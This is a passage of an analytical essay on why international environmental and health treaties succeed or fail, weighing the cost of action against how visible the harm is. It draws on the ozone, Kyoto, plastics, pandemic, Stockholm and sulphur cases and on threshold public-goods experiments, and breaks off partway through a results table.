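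In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), the environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw called cost-benefit analyses of Kyoto "so speculative and incomplete as to be meaningless". Kyoto was meant to be the first of several steps. Developing countries had refused to accept targets until rich countries showed that they would cut their own emissions, so part of Kyoto's value lay in later treaties, whose value nobody could estimate.

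Magraw, a government official for most of the period from 1992 to 2001, doubted that such analyses had much influence on American climate policy. He blamed a Congress hostile to regulation, legislators who defended coal, and a Bush administration that disliked multilateral agreements and had close ties to the oil industry. When one of his staff asked President Bush in 2001 why he would not sign Kyoto, Bush reportedly replied that it wouldn't be cool. Magraw is only one witness, but his account supports the domestic-politics explanation more than it supports Sunstein's.

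The cost of Kyoto was just as uncertain. The Clinton administration estimated that avoiding the last ton of emissions would cost between $14 and $23, assuming that every country took part and made its cuts as cheaply as possible. Barrett thought the real figure could be ten times higher.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk* disputes the ozone estimates too. It says that the EPA grossly overstated the benefits of its ozone rules, and that nobody has measured the long-term increase in ultraviolet radiation that the agency predicted. The institute campaigns against regulation, but the EPA's figures do depend on projections as far ahead as 2165. The agency expected the treaty to prevent more than five million skin cancer deaths in the United States by then. Sunstein used a Canadian study to put the deaths avoided worldwide by 2060 at 333,500, and even on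 those figures the benefits were nearly five times the costs. Kiowa County Press reports a more recent estimate that the treaty and its amendments will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer in the United States by 2100, although EPA researchers helped to produce that one as well.

The ozone result is much safer than the Kyoto result, because it would take a larger error to reverse it. The United States would have lost by acting alone on ozone only if the EPA had overstated the benefits by a factor of about 65. Under Kyoto, the United States would have broken even if the benefits were 27 times the estimate, or about 8 times with worldwide emissions trading. An eightfold error is conceivable in an estimate that covers a century and includes a disputed allowance for catastrophe.

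The final version of the study behind the ozone figures, the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), is dated 1 August 1988, after the United States had ratified the treaty. During the negotiations, the Reagan administration had a shorter memo from the White House Council of Economic Advisers. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987) estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 American deaths, a benefit worth $1,328 billion, at a cost of no more than $13 billion. A further cut of 30% would add only $106 billion in benefits.

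According to Sunstein, the council's analysis helped settle a dispute between the EPA, which wanted strong controls, and the White House budget office, which did not. But the United States had banned CFCs in most aerosols nine years earlier, so the analysis strengthened a policy that was already under way.

### Why ozone protection was cheap and stable

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, the American company DuPont, did not find them especially profitable. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, points out that the same companies were in the best position to make the replacements, so the treaty opened a new market for them as it closed the old one. In most distributive conflicts, the winners have to compensate the losers. Here, many of the expected losers could become winners by changing what they sold, which is harder for a coal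 company to do.

CFC manufacturers had a reason to want a treaty with many members. DuPont warned that if some countries stayed out, other manufacturers would move their production there. To prevent this, the Montreal Protocol bans trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. It also limits consumption (production plus imports minus exports) as well as production, so a member cannot comply by closing its factories and importing the chemicals.

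A ban on trade with non-members gives countries more reason to join a treaty as it grows. Suppose a country loses 3 by joining, and an outsider loses 1 for each member that bans trade with it. If two countries have joined, an outsider loses only 2 by staying out, so it stays out. Once four have joined, it would lose 4, so it prefers to join. In the standard climate model, by contrast, members have more reason to leave as the treaty grows.

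The trade ban thus turns free-riding into a coordination problem, in which each party wants to act if it is confident that the others will. The ozone treaty helped provide that confidence by taking effect only after at least eleven states, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Members have never had to use the ban. Barrett thinks the threat was credible because members worried about losing production to outsiders and so would have wanted to carry it out.

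The ozone treaty also made joining cheaper for poorer countries, which could increase their use of CFCs for ten years before they had to cut it. Many had little to gain from the treaty directly, because the skin cancer it prevents mainly affects people with light skin. India and China argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced over 90% of its CFCs. In 1990 rich countries agreed to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 the payments totaled more than $2.5 billion, which is tiny compared with the benefits the EPA expected for the United States alone.

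Kyoto had no comparable trade ban. Its targets lasted five years, while the ozone treaty's limits were permanent and gave companies a reason to invest in replacements. Kyoto covered the emissions a country produced but not those from making the goods it imported. Barrett thinks better design would have helped, and proposed separate agreements for particular gases and industries. He notes that the ozone treaty has done more to limit climate change than Kyoto set out to do, because CFCs also warm the planet.

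But Montreal's trade restrictions depended partly on the problem being narrow. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs. Negotiators also planned to ban goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with them, and dropped the plan because experts thought it wasn't feasible. Most of a climate treaty's trade restrictions would have to be of this second kind, since a steel bar contains no trace of the coal burned to make it.

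### Skin cancer, the ozone hole and the dates

The legibility explanation also has strong evidence. In 1971, scientists suggested that losing 1% of the ozone layer would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. So when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, people could connect an invisible gas to a disease they already feared. The boycott of aerosol sprays followed. EPA Journal (December 1986) ran articles on a threat to "Earth's protective shield" and on the skin cancer that losing it would cause. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for strong action, ten years before it voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution on climate.

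It is easy to remember these events in the wrong order.

| Date | What happened | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their warning | A theory |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosols | Theory supported by further research |
| March 1985 | States sign the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which sets no limits on CFCs | No clear sign yet of global ozone loss |
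| May 1985 | British scientists publish their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole | A large loss, cause disputed |
| September 1987 | States sign the Montreal Protocol | Cause of the hole still unproven |
| March 1988 | NASA's Ozone Trends Panel reports that CFCs are the main cause | Cause established |
| June 1990 | In London, states agree to end CFC production by 2000 | Cause established |

The panel's report came out six months after the treaty was signed and a day after the Senate approved ratification, although Sunstein lists it among the findings that led to the treaty. States therefore agreed to halve their CFCs before scientists had proved what caused the ozone hole, and they agreed to phase them out completely afterwards.

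The ozone hole was discovered before the treaty, and the discovery made the danger seem more urgent. But a government can act on weak evidence when acting costs little. The American aerosol ban came seven years before the discovery, and some officials later thought the evidence for it had been weak. In 1982, American delegates said that they would not have imposed the ban in 1977 if they had known what they knew by then.

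European governments needed more than the ozone hole to persuade them. They faced the same science as the Americans, but their voters were less interested and their chemical companies had more to lose. CFC exports mattered to Britain, whose government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. Two years after the discovery of the hole, the European Community still wanted only a freeze on CFCs, and the 50% cut was a compromise with the American proposal of 95%. By 1990 the Community supported a complete phase-out. By then scientists had established the cause of the hole and ICI had realised that it could profit from substitutes, so the change does not show which mattered more.

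The timing of the substitutes is less clear than that of the science. American producers began looking for them in the 1970s, as public concern grew and the government restricted CFCs, but they did not change their position on a treaty until 1986. European officials suspected that the Americans had already developed substitutes in secret.

Companies knew that substitutes were feasible before anyone knew what they would cost. Moore's memo of May 1987 advised the government to review the further 30% cut later, when it would have better cost estimates. The EPA's final analysis in 1988 still included a section on what would happen if substitutes arrived late. Controlling CFCs cost less than the EPA had expected. The treaty and the rules that came before it gave companies a reason to innovate, so they produced some of the low cost that people use to explain the treaty.

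### Whether the treaty changed what states did

If countries gained by cutting CFCs on their own, the treaty may only have recorded what they would have done anyway. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued this in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997). According to Sunstein, they showed that many countries had cut their emissions before the treaty took effect, and by more than it required.

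Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, came to the opposite conclusion. They estimated how CFC production varied with income in about 30 countries between 1976 and 1988 and projected that pattern forward. They calculated that production would have tripled over the next fifty years without the treaty. In their data, production rose with income up to about $16,000 a head in 1986 dollars and fell after that, so most of the growth would have come from countries that were still poor.

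Both findings can be true, because one is about early cuts and the other is about the next half-century. The EPA's projection for 2100 supports this, since it shows that American cuts would achieve almost nothing in the long run unless other countries joined in.

Each study also has a weakness. Sunstein raises the possibility that countries that cut early did so because they could see a treaty coming. Swanson and Mason's projection assumes that without a treaty governments would have gone on as they had before 1988. But proof of what caused the ozone hole might have persuaded some of them to act, so the projected tripling is probably too high.

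The Montreal Protocol probably had little effect on what the United States did at first, and a large effect on what China, India and other developing countries did later. In 2016 its members extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, another group of refrigerant gases, using the same design.

### When cost and legibility differ together

The ozone treaty was cheap and addressed a harm that was easy to picture, while Kyoto was expensive and addressed one that was hard to picture. We can't tell from these two cases alone how much of the difference in outcome came from cost and how much from how easy the harm was to picture. Sunstein's figures still allow a rough thought experiment in which the two treaties swap costs but keep their benefits.

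| Net benefit to the US, billions of dollars | At its own cost | At the other treaty's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | 3,554 | 3,250 |
| Kyoto Protocol | −313 | −9 |

Swapping the two treaties' costs ignores inflation between 1985 and 1990, which makes little difference here. The ozone treaty's benefits to the United States would still have far exceeded its costs at Kyoto's price, while Kyoto would have fallen just short of breaking even at the ozone treaty's price. Kyoto cost about 15 times as much, but the ozone treaty's benefits were about 300 times as large. By this measure, the perceived benefit mattered more than the cost, which is evidence against crediting the ozone treaty's success to cheap substitutes alone.

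This does not establish that climate treaties are weak because the harm is hard to see, either. The gap in benefits partly reflects how clear the harm was. Analysts could count skin cancers because ozone loss causes them by a known route, whereas much of the damage from warming was hard to trace or to price. But Kyoto's benefit was also small because the treaty would have done so little, so the small benefit cannot explain why the treaty was weak.

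The swap also leaves out politics. If replacing CFCs had cost the United States $325 billion, chemical companies would have had far more reason to fight the treaty and keep disputing the science. The public might have heard much more about scientific uncertainty and less about skin cancer.

States can agree to substantial cuts without proof of harm, as they did in the ozone treaty. Nor does every member have to fear the harm. Poorer countries with little to gain from preventing skin cancer joined the ozone treaty, which paid their costs and threatened their trade. But neither treaty shows how governments respond to an obvious harm that is expensive to stop, or to a hard-to-see harm that is cheap to stop.

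## Other treaties on which the explanations disagree

Four other sets of negotiations separate the cost of acting from the visibility of the harm better than the ozone and Kyoto treaties do. Plastic waste is easy to see, but limits on plastic production would cost oil producers and manufacturers a great deal. Covid-19 was also plainly a catastrophe, but governments dispute who should pay to prevent the next pandemic. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts persistent organic pollutants, which are long-lived chemicals whose harm is hard to see. Most of them had cheap substitutes. Sulphur from European power stations visibly damaged lakes and forests and was expensive to remove, but much of it fell on the country that emitted it or on its neighbours.

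These classifications are judgements, and any of them could be disputed. People can see a bottle on a beach but not the plastic particles in their bodies, and scientists disagree about how much harm the particles do. Nobody has settled whether the virus behind Covid-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. DDT, one of the Stockholm chemicals, was notorious decades before the treaty.

### The plastics talks

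In March 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on the full life cycle of plastic, including its production (EIN Presswire, *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*). They gave themselves two years, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). If clear harm were enough to produce a strong treaty, the talks should have succeeded. If cost was the main obstacle, they should have broken down over production, the most expensive part of the problem to change.

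Negotiations on a global treaty against plastic pollution failed to produce an agreement in Busan, South Korea, in late 2024. They failed again in Geneva in August 2025, where negotiators did not agree on either of the chair's two compromise drafts. According to Eurocom's *Чилийски дипломат поема преговорите за глобален договор срещу пластмасовото замърсяване* (2026), the main cause was a split between states that want to limit plastic production and oil producers that want the treaty to concentrate on waste management and recycling.

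The two sides have not moved much since. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of production, and the European Union has ruled out a treaty that deals only with waste, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. The United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit on production. The chair resigned, and in February 2026 delegates elected Julio Cordano, a Chilean diplomat, as the new chair. He later wrote a guide for negotiators with optional wording that would exclude from the treaty either plastic production or only the amount produced. Campaigners think the guide weakens key measures, according to SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026). Talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027, five years after governments agreed to hold them.

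The result counts against the idea that visible harm is enough to produce a strong treaty. It isn't a simple case of free-riding either, because the United States and Saudi Arabia want no limits for any country, as with the shipping charge. That looks more like protecting a domestic industry.

Free-riding may better explain why the hundred or so other countries have not gone ahead without them. If they capped only their own production, manufacturers elsewhere could replace it and the oceans would gain little. Small island states would gain a lot from a worldwide cap but cannot bring one about. They import most of their packaged goods, have little land for waste, and are too small as markets to influence foreign companies' packaging, according to Packaging Insights' *COP31*. The hundred or so countries may also be waiting because they still hope for a universal treaty. Cordano told an interviewer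 that he wants one by consensus (The New Indian Express' *Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*), and consensus gives a few producers a veto.

A defender of the legibility explanation could reply that the harm from plastic is less clear than it looks. People see litter, which they can blame on a lack of bins as easily as on factories. That ambiguity helps the oil producers' argument for better waste management. But a hundred governments have traced the problem to production and still have no treaty.

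### The Pandemic Agreement

In December 2021, while Covid-19 was still spreading, governments set up a body to negotiate a pandemic treaty. If a visible catastrophe is enough to make states bind themselves, this treaty should have contained firm duties. The free-rider explanation predicts that states would accept duties only as far as their own benefit justified the burden, and would argue over the rest.

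The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. The day before, 124 countries had voted for it, none had voted against it, and 11 had abstained, including Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Russia, Egypt and Iran, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The United States, which had announced it was leaving the WHO, did not take part.

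The agreement is broad but qualifies most of its duties. In the text published by WHO (2025), each party must draw up plans to detect and prevent outbreaks, but only "subject to the availability of resources". Each must protect the health of people, animals and the environment together, through measures "that it considers appropriate". Governments that fund research on vaccines and medicines must have a policy on grant conditions that help poorer countries get the products, but they can choose the conditions. Companies and states share technology only if they are willing. The agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans. UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge guard against future pandemics* (2025) links that clause to false claims online that the WHO was trying to take control from governments.

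During the Pandemic Agreement talks, the United States and the European Union wanted strong duties to watch for new diseases, while African countries objected that these were unfair and unaffordable, according to GHTC's *Pandemic Agreement Briefer* (2025). To see why, take an invented example in which disease surveillance costs a poor country 5, and an early warning is worth 2 to that country and 30 to the rest of the world. The country would not pay for the surveillance by itself. If other countries paid it 4, it would gain 1 and they would gain 26. This is ordinary free-riding, and money could solve it if the other countries agreed on how to share the bill.

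But developing countries want vaccines as well as money. In the Covid-19 pandemic, many of them shared virus samples quickly and then waited longest for the vaccines. A dose used in one country is no longer available to another, so vaccine doses are not a public good. A government with vaccine factories in its country will be least willing to allow exports when other countries need doses most, so its promise to share is hard to believe.

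Governments left this dispute to an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. African countries want manufacturers to sign binding contracts with the WHO before they receive any data on a pathogen, according to *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Cullinan, 2026). They and their allies also want manufacturers to pay a subscription and license their products to others. The European Union prefers open databases and several routes to access. Its negotiator called the annex "ideologically driven" and complained that it was holding up the whole agreement.

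Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to the WHO as they produce it, at least half as donations and the rest at affordable prices, as The Peninsula reported in April 2025. Third World Network (2025), an advocacy group, calls this the only concrete commitment from manufacturers in the main text and considers it weakly worded. The commitment would apply only after an official declaration of a pandemic emergency.

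No state can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications, which could take years (Greenup and Morich, *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*, 2025). Governments missed their deadline of May 2026 and now aim for May 2027 (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with some progress but no final text, and three more rounds will follow between January and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026).

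Covid-19 got governments to negotiate a treaty in three and a half years, which is fast for so many states, but it did not get them to accept burdensome duties. The September 2026 talks failed to settle the annex even though, as Cullinan notes, a record-breaking Ebola outbreak was under way in the Democratic Republic of Congo. That makes it harder to argue that governments held back because people had stopped worrying about pandemics by 2025, much as concern about the climate fades after a flood. Neither explanation fits the American absence well. Domestic politics is the likelier cause, since the United States had pressed for stronger surveillance in other countries until its government changed.

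### The Stockholm Convention

Persistent organic pollutants break down slowly, travel thousands of kilometres through air and water, and build up in body fat. Scientists have found high levels of them in Inuit people in the Arctic, far from the farms and factories that used them. Nobody can trace one person's illness to one factory. If the main obstacle to treaties were that harm is hard to see, states would have done little about these pollutants. If the main obstacle were cost, states would have given up the chemicals that were cheap to replace and kept the others.

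States adopted the Stockholm Convention in May 2001. It initially controlled twelve chemicals or groups of chemicals, most of them pesticides. More than 180 states have joined, but the United States signed and never ratified. As in the ozone treaty, rich members help pay poorer members' costs. Members have since extended the list to more than 30 entries, but a member can opt out of an addition within a year, so the membership count overstates what each state has accepted.

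Joining was easy partly because many states had little left to give up. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972 and stopped the manufacture of PCBs, oily chemicals used in electrical equipment, in 1979. Other rich countries had passed similar bans before 2001.

DDT gives the clearest evidence on cost. Its harm was perhaps the best known of the original twelve chemicals, because Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* had publicized it in 1962. Yet negotiators gave DDT an exemption with no end date, which lets a member make it and spray it against malarial mosquitoes and other disease-carrying insects if the member has no safe, effective and affordable alternative.

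South Africa had replaced DDT with other insecticides in 1996, but one of the main malarial mosquitoes turned out to be resistant to them. Malaria cases rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000, although heavy rain and resistance to malaria drugs contributed. The government then brought DDT back. *Global trends in the production and use of DDT* (van den Berg et al., 2017) reports that worldwide use of DDT fell by only about 30% between 2001 and 2014.

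PCBs show a similar pattern within a single group of chemicals. Manufacturers found other fluids for new equipment, but destroying the old equipment is expensive. *Persistent Problem* (Melymuk and colleagues, 2022) found that at most 30% of countries were on track to manage their PCB waste safely by the convention's 2028 deadline. More than 10 million tonnes of contaminated material remained, mostly in countries that lacked the means to manage it.

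The same paper makes a rare comparison between members of the convention and a non-member, the United States. Ontario, Canada, and the Czech Republic had cut their stocks of pure PCBs by 99% in ten years, while American stocks had fallen by about 3% since 2006. The convention may have contributed to that difference, but Canada and the European Union also have their own strict PCB laws. Ontario and the Czech Republic are also both well governed, so they do not represent the whole membership.

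### The European sulphur protocols

Sulphur dioxide from burning coal and oil makes rain acidic. By the 1970s Scandinavian lakes were losing their fish, and in the early 1980s Germans became alarmed about dying forests. Power stations needed expensive equipment to remove the sulphur from their smoke.

The free-rider explanation still predicts large cuts, because a country that cut its sulphur emissions got much of the benefit itself. If half of a country's sulphur lands on its own territory and does the same damage there as elsewhere, then without a treaty the country will make half the cuts that would be best for the group, compared with a tenth in the ten-country model. Countries whose sulphur blows abroad will cut less. The legibility explanation predicts that governments will act once they see the damage.

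West Germany fits both predictions. It resisted controls until 1982, then became one of their strongest supporters after foresters reported damage in its own woods. Legibility explains Britain less well. The British government had the same scientific evidence, but the prevailing winds carried much of the country's sulphur towards Scandinavia and the rest of Europe. Britain stayed out of the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which required each member to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount it sent across its borders, by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993.

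The protocol's 21 members together cut their emissions by more than half in that time. But Britain also cut its emissions by more than 30%, as a 1988 European directive took effect and British power companies began to replace coal with gas. In 1994 Britain signed the Oslo Protocol, which set a different target for each country according to how much acid the land and lakes downwind could tolerate.

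Researchers have found little sign that the protocols caused the cuts. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, studied 19 European countries and found no discernible effect of the Helsinki Protocol after allowing for the possibility that the countries most willing to cut were also the most willing to join. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, studied 30 countries from 1960 to 2002 and found no significant effect of either protocol.

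These studies compare countries that joined with countries that did not, so they could miss anything that influenced both groups. For example, since the late 1970s European governments had shared measurements of how much sulphur each country sent to the others, and those figures may have embarrassed Britain, which had not joined, as well as informed the members.

Sulphur and nitrogen oxides both cause acid rain, but European governments cut sulphur more readily. Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997) examined why in *A Tale of Two Collectives*. Nitrogen oxides travel farther than sulphur, and many come from cars, which are harder to control than a few hundred power stations. The damage was about equally visible, so cost and the share of the benefit that stayed in the country making the cuts explain the difference better than visibility does.

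### Results across the cases

| Case | Prediction if cost or free-riding was the main obstacle | Prediction if legibility was the main obstacle | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastics | Deadlock over production | Strong treaty | Deadlock over production |
| Pandemics | Weak duties, dispute over who pays | Firm duties | Weak duties, not yet open for signature |
| Stockholm chemicals | Wide membership, exceptions where substitutes are costly | Little action | Wide membership, exception for DDT, much PCB waste left |
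| Sulphur | Large cuts even without a treaty, less from countries upwind | Cuts once damage is visible | Large cuts inside and outside the treaty |
| Ozone | Strong treaty | Strong treaty | Strong treaty |

The ozone treaty does not help us choose between the explanations, and sulphur helps only a little. The other three results are closer to the predictions based on cost. But countries that resist a treaty because of its cost are not always free-riding. Oil producers resist plastic limits that would hurt their own industries, and countries with malaria kept DDT to protect their own people.

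The answer also depends on whether one counts signatures or changes in behaviour. If one counts signatures, the Stockholm Convention is a great success and the Pandemic Agreement has achieved nothing. Sulphur is one of the best results in the table when measured by the fall in pollution, but the protocols may have caused little of that fall.

The choice of cases probably makes cost look more important than it is. Governments negotiate only about harms that someone has noticed, so the table omits failures to address harms so obscure that nobody proposed a treaty. This makes the record on obscure harms with cheap remedies look better than it is. The table also omits many successes against obvious harms, such as city smog and dirty drinking water, because governments dealt with them through national laws rather than treaties.

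Lead is missing from the table for both reasons. The last filling stations selling leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021, without a treaty to ban it. Yet roughly half of all countries still have no legal limit on lead in paint, although manufacturers can leave it out at little extra cost. The paint poisons children in the countries that allow it, so free-riding cannot explain the lack of action. A more plausible explanation is that parents cannot see the lead or trace its effects.

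## Whether clearer knowledge of harm makes cooperation hold

Evidence, cost and politics tend to change together in the history of treaties, so the record can't show what better evidence would do by itself. In models and laboratory games, researchers can change only what the players know. The results suggest that clearer evidence of harm is unlikely to produce a strong treaty, except when damage jumps at a threshold that everyone knows.

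### Doubling the perceived benefit

In the ten-country treaty model, each country gains *b* from every unit of abatement, and the cost of its own abatement rises with a slope of *c*. No stable treaty has more than three members, whatever *b* and *c* are. This limit would still hold if scientists described the harm so clearly that every government doubled its estimate of *b*.

| | Total abatement without a treaty | With the stable treaty | With full cooperation | Stable treaty as a share of full cooperation |
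|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 1, *c* = 1 | 10 | 16 | 100 | 16% |
| *b* doubles to 2 | 20 | 32 | 200 | 16% |
| *c* halves to 0.5 | 20 | 32 | 200 | 16% |

Every country abates twice as much, which is a gain for the climate. But the treaty still has three members, and total abatement is still 16% of what would be best for the world. Cheaper abatement has the same effect.

The better evidence also shows governments a larger loss from failing to cooperate, but it gives them no new reason to stay in a large treaty. When *b* is 1, a member of the stable treaty ends with 11.5, compared with 50 under full cooperation. When *b* is 2, it ends with 46 instead of 200.

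Clearer knowledge of harm can even reduce the number of countries that abate under a treaty. In the all-or-nothing example, all ten countries abate when the perceived benefit is 0.51, but only three do when it is 2, because three are then enough to make abatement worthwhile.

The result changes if abatement has a limit. A country can't cut more than it emits unless it removes carbon dioxide from the air. Suppose each of the ten countries can abate at most 10 units and *c* stays at 1.

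| Perceived benefit *b* | Members of the stable treaty | Total abatement with that treaty | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 32 | 100 |
| 5 | 2 | 60 | 100 |
| 10 | Any number | 100 | 100 |

Clearer knowledge of harm now closes the gap, although the treaty does not grow. If the perceived benefit *b* rises tenfold, from 1 to 10, each of ten equal countries gains enough on its own to cover the cost of even its most expensive unit, so it cuts everything it can without a treaty. With *b* at 1, a tenfold fall in the cost *c*, from 1 to 0.1, would do the same. On the EPA's figures, the United States' own benefit from cutting CFCs was large enough to put it in this position.

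### Damage that jumps at a threshold

The discussion so far has assumed that each tonne of emissions does the same damage. Damage may instead jump at a threshold, for example if warming beyond some level makes an ice sheet collapse. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) found that if countries know where the threshold is and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs, a treaty can easily coordinate them to stay on the safe side. If avoiding it is worth only a little more than it costs, treaties typically achieve modest cuts. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not change these results, but uncertainty about where the threshold is normally makes coordination fail. In a working-paper version, Barrett (2012) also found that it matters little whether extreme values of the threshold are very unlikely or only fairly unlikely.

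*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) illustrates the reason with a game. Ten players start with €31 each and can spend up to €11 of it on poker chips that represent abatement. Each player can buy ten chips at €0.10, which represent ordinary emissions cuts. Each can also buy ten at €1, which represent a technology such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip bought pays €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group buys fewer chips than the threshold, every player loses €15.

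Suppose everyone knows the threshold is 150, and each player plans to buy 15 chips. Anyone who buys one fewer saves €1 but loses €15 in the catastrophe, so nobody does. That loss deters free-riding, so the other players don't have to punish it. But a player who expects the others to buy nothing should also buy nothing, because no one can reach 150 alone. The players therefore face a coordination problem, as countries do under the ozone treaty's trade ban.

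If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 1% of €15, or €0.15, to the buyer. With the usual €0.05, the buyer gets back €0.20 from an expensive chip that cost €1, while the whole group gains €2, so players again have a reason to free-ride. If all ten players bought every chip they could, each would finish with €30, but self-interested players buy none and finish with €16.

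What matters is how far one chip moves the odds. Call the loss to each player *X*, the width of the range *W* and the price of an expensive chip *p*, and let *b* again be the buyer's own benefit from a chip. If the others are doing their share, a player gains by buying the last chip when

*X*/*W* + *b* ≥ *p*

With the numbers in the game, this holds only if *W* is no more than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Uncertainty about the loss doesn't change this limit for a player who goes by averages. If the loss could be €10 or €20 with equal odds, the average is still €15, so the player would buy the same number of chips.

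### How precisely players must know the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction on 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, with ten groups of ten for each version of the threshold. The players first proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. They then made a single purchase of chips with real money.

| Threshold | Value of the last chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
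|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between the second and third rows, where the value of the last chip falls below its price of €1. The six other groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the last three rows, only one of the thirty groups reduced the chance of catastrophe, by 7%. Differences were highly significant between versions on opposite sides of the predicted line, but not between versions on the same side.

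The players were less selfish than the model assumes. The model predicts that players will buy nothing when the range of possible thresholds is wide, but many bought their ten cheap chips. When the threshold lay between 100 and 200, most players bought either none or ten, and only two of the 100 players bought all 20.

Barrett and Dannenberg had also tested the two kinds of uncertainty in an earlier experiment, published in 2012. They reported that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not affect cooperation, while uncertainty about the threshold made it collapse.

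Real climate thresholds are harder still for governments, because it is difficult to assign probabilities to many of them at all (Titton 2026, *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*). *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* tested the effect of this kind of ignorance. All groups succeeded when they knew the threshold. Groups generally did worse when it was uncertain, and especially badly when they did not know the odds either.

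### How likely the loss has to be

Uncertainty about the size of a loss may not harm cooperation, but a belief that the loss is unlikely can. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game that most later researchers have adapted. Six players start with €40 each and pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. Together they need to raise €120, an average of €20 each. If they fall short, they lose whatever money they have left with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

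| Chance of losing everything | Each player keeps, if all pay €20 | Each keeps on average, if nobody pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | Half of the groups reached the target |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | Most groups failed |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | Most groups failed |

When the risk was 10%, the players did better as a group by keeping their money, so their failure to reach the target was not free-riding. Governments that think a catastrophe is unlikely are in the same position. The legibility explanation is right for them, and they won't act until they take the risk seriously.

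That explanation fits the 90% version less well. The players knew the target, knew that they would almost certainly lose everything if they missed it, and could reach it by contributing half their money. Half of the groups still narrowly missed it. Each player was tempted to pay a little less and let the others make up the difference.

### Warnings that arrive halfway

Governments decide repeatedly, and scientists may learn more about a threshold as the world approaches it. To study this, Hurlstone, White and Newell adapted Milinski's game in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025). They had 240 people from an Australian university play in groups of six and gave each player $40 to start. Players made proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. Halfway through, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the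 range of possible thresholds.

| What players knew about the threshold | Average group total | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–$240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0–$240, then $84–$156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0–$240, then $108–$132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning raised second-half contributions to about the level of groups that had known the threshold all along. With ten groups per version, however, the difference between 70% and 30% was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning paid the $132 that would have made them safe, although that was just $22 per player.

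These players were again more generous than theory predicts. Purely self-interested players facing the widest range would have paid about $11 between them, not $101. Even so, most groups fell short of $120.

In threshold games with an uncertain threshold, players' pledges tend to fall short of their proposals, and their payments fall short of their pledges. Hurlstone and colleagues see a parallel in the Paris Agreement, under which countries have pledged less than their common goal requires. They expect emissions cuts to fall short of the pledges too.

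A warning can also show that the threshold is closer than people thought and will cost more to avoid. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested this on 750 people recruited online, in groups of five with 40 tokens each. A group that contributed too little to avoid the threshold lost 90% of its remaining tokens. Each version of the experiment had 25 groups.

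| Threshold, in tokens | Benchmark | Groups that reached the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 50–150 | 100 | 80% |
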